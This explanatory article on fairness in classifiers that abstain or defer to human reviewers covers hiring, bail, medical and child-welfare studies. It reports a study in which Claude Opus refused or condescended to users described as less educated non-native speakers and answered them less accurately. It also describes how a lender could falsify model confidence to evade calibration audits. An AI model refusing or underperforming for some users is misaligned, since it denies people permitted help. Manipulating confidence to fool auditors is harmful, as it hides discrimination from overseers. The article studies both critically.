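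*FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) tested this method and several others on five datasets. On US income data, the most accurate method abstained on 17% of people and cut the error rate from 22% to 18%. But the gap between the groups in the share predicted to have a high income barely changed, going from 18 points to 19. A measure of the gap in error rates fell from 17 points to 15, and abstaining on random people had the same effect. Rosenblatt and Witter write that their findings seem "directly opposed" to one of Cooper and colleagues' main claims.

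The two studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Removing errors may not equalize the share of each group that gets a favorable prediction, because if real incomes differ between groups, accurate predictions will too. The disagreement about error rates is harder to explain, though it may reflect the choice of datasets and baselines. Neither study found anything like the collapse for blond men in CelebA. But their groups were mostly large, so the results may not apply to a group with 100 cases.

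Rosenblatt and Witter also found that some people's self-consistency changed drastically with the maximum depth of the decision trees, even though models of every depth were about equally accurate. A developer's choice of depth could therefore determine whether some applicants get an automatic decision or go to a recruiter.

A gain in accuracy doesn't show how evenly a system abstains across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a student will answer the next math question correctly, using data on 1,493 students from the learning platform Eedi. When three models each abstained on their most uncertain 20% of predictions, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points from about 72%. The withheld predictions were wrong roughly one and a half times as often as the rest, but about six in ten would still have been right.

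Abstention rates were nearly even by gender, at 19% to 22%, but were higher for students in Years 9 to 11 (22% to 29%) than for those in Years 5 to 8 (15% to 18%). Mitton and colleagues think the difference is because older students face harder math. The weakest quarter of students had the lowest rate, 16% to 17%, which they consider reassuring because it means the models do not send struggling students to a teacher by default. It could also be a bad sign, because the models often predict failure confidently on hard questions, and a confident prediction that a weak student will fail is unlikely to be sent to a teacher to check. The study excluded students with fewer than 100 recorded answers, so it did not test abstention on those with the least data. Nearly equal abstention rates for boys and girls also do not establish that accuracy improved equally for both.

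### Do language models withhold more from some users?

Chatbots can also decline to answer, but often for reasons other than uncertainty, such as a safety rule or an assumption about the user.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, with and without a short description of the user. Anthropic's Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the time for users described as less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.61% when there was no description. Sometimes Claude said the subject was outside the user's experience, though it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more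 often than anyone else, but all three models were less accurate for them on the questions about misconceptions.

A language model wrote many of the descriptions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions relied on stereotypes, which may have exaggerated the effect. The three models are also more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The closest later studies suggest that newer models may be less prone to such refusals, but they tested something different. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open-weight models to adopt personas, such as a Black or Muslim person, and rate text for offensiveness. An early model, Llama 2 13B, refused 87% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Google's Gemma 2 9B went against this trend, refusing 13% of the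 time when both earlier Gemma models had refused less than 1%. In general, the persona mattered less in more capable models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) described the user instead, using 2,700 profiles that varied in education, race, gender, age and politics. A stated ideology changed the political slant of the answers far more than education or race did, but a change in slant is not a refusal to answer.

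Evidence on languages addresses scarce data more directly, because some languages have little text to train on. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) tested methods that researchers had developed in English for getting language models to abstain. The paper reports that these methods did 8.4% worse on average in languages with little data. Letting the model learn from feedback in related languages improved the accuracy of its abstentions by up to 9.2%.

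More recent results depend on the model and even on the prompt. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable math problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt alerted them to unsolvable problems, multilingual models spotted these about equally often in all three languages but wrongly abstained on more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. With a standard prompt, two Qwen3 models wrongly abstained less often in Greek than in English.

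Refusals on sensitive subjects vary just as much between languages. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests models on requests that would shift power, found that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning refused 86% of them in Swahili and 8% in English, while Nova 2 Lite refused 48% and 18%. These were two of 24 models, and their Swahili output was so poor that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in GPT-5.2, which refused 169 neutral prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. GPT-5.2 probably refused more in English because developers train models to refuse mainly in English, so particular English words can trigger a refusal when their Swahili equivalents do not.

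The strongest models now almost never explicitly refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked each of four commercial models 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. The oldest, GPT-4o, refused 1.5% of them in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and none in English, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any of the three. GPT-5.4's answers were also about as good in the languages with less data as in the others. Many open-weight models were much weaker in these languages. Across all 14 models that took the multiple-choice and logic questions, accuracy was on average 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu. *HealMed* measured refusals only for commercial models, so it is unclear whether the open-weight models decline more often in Zulu or give more wrong answers.

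## Can the rule for abstaining be made fair between groups?

In the hiring example, a single uncertainty threshold sends 10% of group A and 40% of group B to a recruiter. The remaining automatic decisions are right 94% of the time for group A and 75% for group B. A member of group B could object to either gap, but closing one can widen the other, so an employer has to define "fair" before choosing a rule.

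### Four meanings of "fair"

The simplest standard is for the system to abstain equally often in every group. Mitton and colleagues used it to check their models of math students, but they did not count higher abstention rates for older students as unfair, because those students face harder questions. By the same reasoning, the 40% rate for group B would not count as unfair if its members are harder to predict, even if only because the employer has so little data on them.

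Another standard is equal accuracy among the people who get an automatic decision. A weaker one is that abstaining more should never lower accuracy for any group. An employer could also ask whether the final decisions, after human review, are equally good for both groups, rather than judging the automatic decisions separately.

The table compares three rules that each send 130 cases to review. It assumes, purely for illustration, that the recruiter judges 80% of the cases from each group correctly.

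| | One threshold | Equal abstention rates | Review all of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A sent to review | 90 (10%) | 117 (13%) | 30 (3%) |
| Group B sent to review | 40 (40%) | 13 (13%) | 100 (100%) |
| Wrong automatic decisions, group A | 45 | 44 | 75 |
| Wrong automatic decisions, group B | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| Final decisions right, group A | 93.0% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Final decisions right, group B | 77.0% | 75.7% | 80.0% |

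Equal abstention rates require a different confidence threshold for each group. The employer has to send the recruiter 27 members of group A about whom the model is 93% confident, and let the model decide on 27 members of group B about whom it is only 58% confident. As a result, group B gets about seven more wrong automatic decisions.

No threshold raises group B's accuracy above 75%, so the employer can make accuracy equal only by making the decisions about group A worse. To bring group A down to 75%, the employer would have to let the model decide all 90 of group A's uncertain cases and only about 116 of its 810 confident ones. Nobody would want this, but a rule requiring only equal accuracy allows it. The "never worse" standard forbids it, but also accepts the single threshold, which widens the gap between the groups.

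Final decisions are closest to equal when the recruiter reviews everyone in group B. But this rule has the most unequal abstention rates, and it leads to 101 wrong decisions in total instead of 86. This is because the recruiter's reviews prevent more errors on group A's uncertain cases, where the model is right only half the time. And if she were right about only 70% of group B, reviewing them all would be worse for them than never abstaining.

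A model can meet standards based on accuracy by abstaining on almost everyone, so Rosenblatt and Witter pay close attention to the abstention rate. In one of their comparisons, methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures, so an ordinary uncertainty threshold is unlikely to produce fairness by accident.

### Making confidence mean the same thing in every group

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, aimed for the "never worse" standard. Their condition, sufficiency, is that a person's group should not help predict the outcome once the model's internal features for that person are known. This is written Y ⊥ D | Φ(X), where Y is the outcome, D the group and Φ(X) the features.

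Sufficient features allow us to compute a confidence score that is calibrated within each group. Bu and colleagues prove that with such a score, raising the confidence threshold never lowers any group's accuracy. For example, if group B's accuracy were 93% at 93% confidence and 58% at 58% confidence, removing the cases at 58% would raise the group's average accuracy. In the hiring example, group B's accuracy is 75% at both confidence levels, so removing those cases leaves the average unchanged.

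The developer moves a model toward sufficiency by adding a penalty during training. Each group gets its own small predictor, which uses the shared features. For each person, the training program compares the prediction from their own group's predictor with one from a randomly chosen predictor. If the own-group predictor does better, group membership still carries information that the features lack, and the penalty adjusts the features until the predictors agree. The developer needs group labels for training, but the finished system does not need to know an applicant's group.

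Bu and colleagues measured the gap in precision, the share of "yes" predictions that are right. On census data, they kept only 50 high earners of one sex to imitate a badly skewed dataset. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the precision gap between men and women was about 22 points with ordinary training, 12 with group DRO and 2 with the sufficiency penalty. Average accuracy fell from about 93% to 89%. On celebrity photographs, the penalty cut the gap from 9 points to 1 and raised accuracy. On chest X-rays, it halved a 6-point gap, while group DRO widened it to 8.

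The census result is the most relevant to a group with little data, and it is also where fairness reduced accuracy the most. Precision also isn't all that matters in hiring, because a model could be equally precise for both groups and still turn away far more suitable applicants from one of them.

Even perfect calibration doesn't make decisions equally reliable across groups. Suppose accepted applicants average a score of 0.95 in group A and 0.82 in group B. If the scores are calibrated, 5% of acceptances in group A are mistakes and 18% in group B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) derives the best rules for turning calibrated scores into yes-or-no decisions that satisfy sufficiency, which requires each decision to be equally reliable across groups. However, the rules require knowing each person's group and sometimes decide at random. The paper also points out that a single threshold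 that ignores group membership typically cannot satisfy any of the three most prominent fairness criteria. Calibration can also make abstention rates more unequal, since accurate confidence scores would send all of group B to review.

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, applied the "never worse" standard to models that predict a number, such as a patient's medical costs. They call it monotonic selective risk. If MSE(τ, d) is the average squared error for group d when the model answers only cases with uncertainty of at most τ, the standard requires

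MSE(τ, d) ≤ MSE(τ′, d) for every group d whenever τ < τ′.

They built a small artificial example to show how a model can fail. The outcome is the sum of two features, X₁ and X₂, plus random noise. In the majority, which makes up 90% of the population, the noise has a variance of 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂. In the minority it is 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂). The noise therefore grows with X₂ in the majority and shrinks with it in the minority. A model that does not see group membership estimates the average of the two, weighted 90 to 10. With X₁ at 0.5, the variances are:

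| | Model's estimate | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ = 0 | 0.065 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| X₂ = 1 | 0.185 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

As the threshold becomes stricter, the model keeps cases with a low X₂, which are the least predictable for the minority, and abstains on the minority's most predictable cases. Basing uncertainty on X₁ alone solves this problem because noise grows with X₁ in both groups, but it slightly raises the overall error.

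In 1,000 real insurance records, 338 of them for men, an ordinary model's error also fell for women and rose for men as it abstained more. Shah and colleagues then trained models with penalties similar to the sufficiency penalty, again using group labels only in training. The average error for men fell by about 60% with one type of network and 30% with another, although the results varied a lot between runs. In data on violent crime in 1,994 US communities, the error for communities that were at least 20% Black fell by 14% but was still more than six times the error for the others. Abstaining improved predictions for both kinds of community, so the model roughly met the standard even though most of the gap remained.

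### Setting a rate for each group

The operator can also choose each group's abstention rate directly. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) proposes a method in which the rates could be 13% for both groups, or 10% for one and 40% for the other. The algorithm then looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors while predicting yes for the same share of answered cases in each group, a requirement known as demographic parity.

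The best such rule abstains on everyone whose score falls within a band, and the band's center and width depend on the person's group. The system therefore needs each applicant's group as an input when it makes a decision, which raises the question of whether group-specific thresholds are legal.

Schreuder and Chzhen tested abstention rates of 1% to 20%, using the same rate for men and women. On 1,000 German credit records, abstaining on 1% of people was enough to keep the original model's accuracy while making approval rates considerably more equal. On a much larger set of census records, moderate abstention rates were enough to match or exceed the original accuracy.

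The adjustment step uses people whose outcomes are unknown, so an employer that has hired few members of group B can still use the group's applications, which may be plentiful. The guarantee weakens when there are fewer of them. Schreuder and Chzhen's formula implies that, with two groups and 95% confidence, the abstention rate for group B could miss its target by as much as 26 points with 100 applications from the group, and by 2.4 points with 10,000. These are worst-case bounds, and the usual miss would be much smaller. Schreuder and Chzhen also warn that they assume the reviewers are accurate and fair.

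Abstention can make a system look fairer without changing anybody's result. If a model accepts 30 people out of 100 and abstains on 10 it would have rejected, its acceptance rate among answered cases rises from 30% to 33%, but it has not accepted anyone new. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts acceptances as a share of everyone in the group, including those sent to review.

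Yin and colleagues' method minimizes errors on the answered cases under three limits. The gap between groups must stay within a chosen size, the abstention rate in each group must stay within a cap, and each group's accuracy must be no worse than it was without abstention. The system may also flip a prediction from yes to no or the reverse. They show why flipping can be necessary with an example of two groups whose acceptance rates are 30% and 70%, where the operator allows a gap of 10 points and an abstention rate of 10%. Abstaining on accepted members of the second group lowers its rate only to 60%. Flipping another 20 in every 100 from yes to no lowers it to 40%, which meets the limit on the gap.

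The "no harm" in the title refers to a group's accuracy, but people whose acceptance becomes a rejection may still consider themselves harmed. The limit on accuracy pushes the method to flip predictions that were wrong, but a group's accuracy can stay the same while the errors move to other people. Suppose the share of qualified people is 30 percentage points higher in one group than in the other, and the model is wrong about 10% of each group. Yin and colleagues' theorem implies that the groups' acceptance rates can come within 10 points of each other without any abstention. This happens if all the errors in the more qualified group are rejections of qualified people, and all the errors in the other group are acceptances of unqualified people.

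Bringing the rates within 5 points of each other requires abstaining on at least 5.6% of the group with more qualified members and nobody in the other, so the first group bears the burden of review. Because Yin and colleagues expected objections to such unequal abstention rates, they also analyzed a version with nearly equal ones and found that it makes more errors overall.

The exact solution requires the true outcomes, so it can be computed only for the training data. Two neural networks learn to approximate it for new people, using each person's features and score but not a group label. On the training data, they matched 80% to 96% of its decisions on whether to abstain and 76% to 98% of its decisions on whether to flip. In tests on income, reoffending and law school data, the method usually narrowed the gap between groups more than learning to defer or the sufficiency penalty did, and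 lost less accuracy. A group's accuracy sometimes fell slightly, so the guarantee of no harm does not strictly hold for new people.

More recent methods change the reason for abstaining. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that withholds a prediction if it is uncertain or seems unfair. It does so in an explainable way, which should help a recruiter understand why a case has been sent for review.

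*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that most methods check only broad groups, not the smaller subgroups within them, such as deaf women. It also argues that abstaining on low confidence affects small subgroups most. It proposes a statistical test of whether any consistent prediction exists for a subgroup. If the subgroup has too few cases to tell, the method relies on the broader groups its members belong to instead of abstaining. This spares small subgroups from routine review, but it could repeat the original mistake if, say, a gap in employment means something different for them than for the broader group.

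### What happens when people see the model's uncertainty

Instead of deciding alone or abstaining, a system can use conformal prediction to show a person the set of answers it has not ruled out. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether people's decisions become fairer when each group has its own cut-off, chosen so that the sets include the correct answer equally often for every group. They found that this made the decisions less fair.

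They recruited 600 paid participants online, 200 for each of three tasks:

- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with 20 options and results compared by the person's age group
- naming an occupation from a short biography, with 10 options and results compared by gender
- naming the emotion in a voice recording, with 8 options and results compared by the speaker's gender

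For each task, 50 participants got no help, 50 saw sets from a common cut-off, 50 saw sets from separate cut-offs, and 50 saw sets from a method that fixes the average number of answers across all cases. The target capture rate was 90%. Each participant practiced on 20 cases and then answered 50, which gave 30,000 answers in total.

Cresswell and colleagues calculated how much the sets improved the odds of a right answer for each group and divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A result of 1 means every group benefited equally.

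| Task | Common cut-off | Separate cut-offs | Fixed average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

Separate cut-offs were less fair than a common one in all three tasks. On the photographs, they reduced the largest gap in capture rates from 11.4 points to 2.6, but increased the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 answers to 3.16. Compared with no help, the odds of a right answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people, although the fall was not statistically significant. This is probably because a set has to be longer to capture the right answer as often for a group the model is less accurate on, and a long list of possible answers is not much help.

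Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups sets of equal size instead. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against equal capture rates, because none of the methods they tested was designed to equalize set sizes between groups. They base the recommendation on a correlation across their experiments, and the experiment with biographies is an exception. The fixed-average method gave sets of almost exactly the same size for women's and men's biographies, but the odds of a right answer rose by 91% for women's and 42% for men's.

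In a yes-or-no decision such as hiring, the only set with more than one answer is "yes or no", which gives a recruiter no information. Raising group B's capture rate would therefore leave the recruiter without help on more of that group's members. But equalizing capture rates doesn't always conflict with equalizing set sizes. In many versions of Broden and colleagues' unemployment model, giving both answers for more non-German women would have brought their capture rate and average set size closer to everyone else's.

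Separate cut-offs are also unreliable for small groups. If an employer sets one from 100 past cases and aims for a capture rate of 90%, the true rate will usually fall between 84% and 95%.

### False uncertainty

All of these methods assume that the operator wants to be fair. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that does not. Openly rejecting applicants from a certain group could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model report low confidence about them and sends them to a review so demanding that many give up. The regulator sees few rejections and a system that seems cautious.

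Rabanser and colleagues prove that a lender can alter a neural network's confidence for a chosen set of people and leave its outputs for everyone else unchanged. They also show how to do this in practice through training. The altered model still ranks the right answer highest for the chosen people, so it remains useful to the lender, and an audit that checks only accuracy will not detect the change.

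The manipulation does show up in the model's calibration. If a model reports 55% confidence in predictions that turn out right 90% of the time, its reported confidence is too low. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose that an outside auditor run the model on a reference dataset and check whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is within a public limit. The lender may not want to reveal its model, so the audit uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets the auditor verify that the results come from the model the lender really uses without learning anything about its inner workings.

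The reference dataset has to include people like those the lender is targeting, which is difficult if the group is small. Suppose the lender targets 20 people in a reference set of 1,000, with the 35-point gap described above. They make up 2% of the set, so they add only 0.7 points to the expected calibration error, and an auditor who allows an error of 2 points could easily miss the gap. Checking the group separately would expose a gap that large even with 20 people. But a lender with an 80% threshold could instead report 75% confidence in predictions that are right 85% of the time. If the model is right about 17 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 64% to 95%, so the auditor could not rule out that 75% was correct. Detecting a 10-point gap takes at least 50 people from the group, and detecting it reliably takes more.

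Calibration can also be poor by accident, especially for a group with little data, so failing the audit does not prove bad intent. The audit covers only the model, so a lender with bad intent could pass by reporting accurate confidence scores and still make the human review slow enough to drive applicants away.

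## What happens to the people who are handed to human reviewers?

Deferral reduces errors only if the reviewer is wrong less often than the model would have been on the same cases. A reviewer can meet this condition for one group and fail it for another. In the hiring example, the model would have been wrong about 45 of the 90 applicants it defers from group A (50%) and 10 of the 40 from group B (25%). A recruiter who is wrong about 30% of the deferred applicants in each group prevents 18 errors in group A and adds 2 in group B.

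| Recruiter's error rate | Errors on A's 90 deferred cases (model: 45) | Errors on B's 40 deferred cases (model: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 18 | 8 |
| 30% | 27 | 12 |
| 40% | 36 | 16 |

The condition is stricter once the employer counts the cost of a review. Let m be the model's error rate on the deferred cases and h the recruiter's. If an error costs $5,000 and a review $1,000, as before, deferring saves money when

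$5,000 × (m − h) > $1,000, that is, when h < m − 0.2.

Human review saves more than it costs only if the recruiter is wrong about fewer than 30% of group A's deferred applicants and fewer than 5% of group B's. If she is wrong about 20% of both, reviewing group A's cases costs $90,000 and prevents $135,000 worth of errors, while reviewing group B's costs $40,000 and prevents only $10,000 worth. The employer's 80% threshold doesn't account for the recruiter's errors.

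The employer may not notice that reviews help group B so little, because the model is equally confident about the deferred applicants in both groups, and 40 cases are too few to measure the model's real error rate precisely. The recruiter's error rate is even harder to measure, since nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

### Do reviewers beat the model?

Bail courts have the same problem, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this in a study of 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any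 reason, and did so for 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

The method relies on defendants arrested at the same time and place getting a judge more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score, so their defendants show roughly how everyone below that score would behave if released. Angelova and colleagues fitted a line through all the judges' results, extended it to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for a range of scores. They could then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release and had released as many people as each judge did.

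About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, although this figure has a wide margin of error. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Years of experience did not predict who they were, but former police officers were much less likely to be among them. The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as signs of mental illness or drug problems. The weaker ones detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

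These results don't apply directly to deferral. The judges saw the recommendation and chose when to overrule it, whereas a model that abstains defers the cases where its estimated risk of error is high. Reviewers should therefore do better relative to the model on those cases. The judges also usually decided from a short report before the hearing, while a recruiter who interviews an applicant has more information.

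Evidence from hiring supports the same conclusion. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who appeared to override the test's recommendations more often than others with similar applicant pools made worse hires on average. An earlier version of the paper, which covers 131 of the firms' locations, reports that workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good hire, and neither result shows whether managers judged some groups of applicants less well than others.

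A reviewer's general accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on deferred cases, because people and models often find the same cases hard. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Volunteers correctly label ordinary photographs from these cameras about 96% of the time, but this experiment used 80 photographs on which a model had abstained. When participants did not see the model's prediction, they correctly labelled 66% of the photographs that the model would have got right and 51% of those it would have got wrong, the latter no better than chance.

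Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model would be right on exactly half of them. In ordinary use, it was right on about 58% of the photographs it deferred. With that mix, the participants would have been right on about 60%, so deferring to them would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Whether a reviewer can do better than the model depends partly on why the model is unsure. Sargeant and colleagues point out that when a model predicts whether a borrower will default, an unaided loan officer has no better access to the future than the model does. Reviewing the same file can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but a reviewer may be able to reduce epistemic uncertainty by getting new information, such as what an unfamiliar university teaches. Deferral is therefore most promising when the reviewer has information that the model lacks and enough time to use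 it.

### Are reviewers equally good for every group?

Human reviewers may also have little experience with the people who are scarce in a model's training data. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries, who could name up to three possible diseases for each. Dermatologists included the right one 38% of the time and primary care doctors 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Primary care doctors who said that most or all of their patients were white were seven points less accurate on dark skin.

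The doctors then saw a suggestion from an AI system that was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate for all skin tones. For the study's eight main diseases, the accuracy of doctors' first-choice diagnoses rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care doctors. But primary care doctors benefited more when the patient had light skin, so the AI widened the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin by about five percentage points. It had no clear effect on the gap for dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suspect that primary care doctors know too little about how diseases look on dark skin to confirm or reject a suggestion.

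The baseline figures also suggest how poor a choice of reviewer can be. If a primary care doctor's first choice is right 13% of the time, deferring to that doctor helps only on cases where the AI would be wrong more than 87% of the time. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. They had to type in a diagnosis and had only a single photograph, while the AI chose from nine categories.)

Doctors also requested extra checks unevenly. Primary care doctors were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist than patients with light skin. Dermatologists said they would order biopsies more often on dark skin for two common diseases that are not life-threatening, but less often for a type of lymphoma that can be fatal.

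Human judgment can also be fairer than a model. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores calls to a child-abuse hotline, and workers decide whether to investigate the family. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk.

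| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been. But the gap in their decisions barely changed when the tool was introduced, so they may have carried on much as before. It is also unclear whether their decisions were better. The original analysis found the tool 4.5 points more accurate than the workers. With corrected data from the county, the tool was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can settle the question.

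*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found a different problem in a randomized trial in another US county. The trial covered 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five social workers. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score for the child's risk of entering foster care. Without access to the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another low-risk child. With access, the rates were similar. Only 170 of the children were Black, and some subgroups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the true difference could be much smaller.

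Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The improvement was largest in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure. This gives some reason not to withhold predictions in hard cases. However, the workers' uncertainty is not the same as the model's, and the trial didn't test hiding scores only when the model was unsure.

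The two child-welfare studies differ on whether people or algorithms treat Black families more unequally. In both, workers who could see a score did not follow it automatically. Grimon and Mills estimate that using the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers made when they could see it. Neither study supports the assumption that sending a case to a person and hiding the prediction makes the decision fairer.

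### Deferring to a biased reviewer

To make learning to defer fairer when reviewers are worse for one group, Madras and colleagues add a penalty for unfairness to the loss that the system minimizes:

Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × reviewer's loss] + α × unfairness.

Here s is 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if it doesn't. Unfairness is the average of two gaps between the groups, one in false positive rates and one in false negative rates, and α determines how much it counts. Because both gaps are calculated from the final decisions, deferring a difficult case to someone who will handle it unfairly doesn't improve the system's score.

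The reviewer may have information that the model lacks. Madras and colleagues note that this information could help the reviewer judge one group but mislead them about another, in which case the system should mostly defer cases from the first group. They tested three kinds of simulated reviewer: one accurate but indifferent to fairness, one strongly biased, and one inconsistent for some groups. They report that deferring to the biased or inconsistent reviewer could still make the whole process more accurate, fairer or both.

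If a recruiter is wrong about 30% of people in each group, a system that minimizes errors would send her group A's uncertain cases and decide all of group B's automatically. Group B would get fewer wrong decisions than if she reviewed its cases, but its members would get no human review, even though the model is wrong about a quarter of them. The alternative is to train the recruiter or give her more information, so that her reviews of group B become more accurate than the model's decisions.

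### How abstention changes the reviewer

Most evaluations of deferral combine a model's predictions with decisions that people made earlier without AI, on the assumption that people will decide the same way when a model hands them a case. But participants in the experiment with wildlife photographs were more accurate when a message told them that the model had deferred (61.9%) than when they saw only the photograph (58.4%). Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. Adding the model's prediction lowered accuracy. When the prediction was wrong and participants saw it without the message, they were right only 42% of the time.

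Doctors reacted less well to a similar message. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong.

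The results below cover the conditions for which the model's prediction was, or would have been, withheld.

| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding misleading predictions stopped clinicians from giving unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed ones as when they saw the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still shown for other conditions may have drawn attention away from the missing one. The problem was mostly among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work,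 so practice may help, but this comparison was exploratory and the two groups also differed in age and training.

This experiment was unusually favorable to deferral because the researchers used the right answers to decide which predictions to withhold. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong, so almost any reviewer would have beaten the model on them. A real system withholds many predictions that would have been right.

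The two experiments may differ because the wildlife model abstained on a whole photograph, while the medical model withheld one prediction and showed others. Hiring software that scores several competencies and leaves one blank would be closer to the medical case, and recruiters might read the blank as a low score.

A missing recommendation can affect a decision even if the reviewer has all the same facts. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with others in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the system advised it. If this is right, a defendant on whom the system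 abstains loses the chance of a lenient recommendation, and a cautious judge may detain people who would otherwise have gone home.

In the child-protection trial, by contrast, withholding the score made little difference beyond the loss of the score. A temporary fault stopped workers from seeing it for 11% of the children in the group with access, and these children did about as well as those whose teams never had access. Abstentions might have a different effect, because workers could infer something about the child from an abstention that they would not infer from a fault.

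### Review as a burden

Human review takes time even when it reaches the right answer, and some reviewers treat the person as a suspect. The evidence on these harms comes from systems that send people to review because they look risky, and from systems that send people to review when the software can't reach an answer. Only the second kind abstains, but the first shows what can happen when an organization singles people out for human checks.

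From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for manual checks. For part of that time, the model counted whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who checked the highest-scoring claims had no information about why the model had picked those claims, and that families' benefits were suspended during hostile investigations. Parents who had made small mistakes could lose the whole benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

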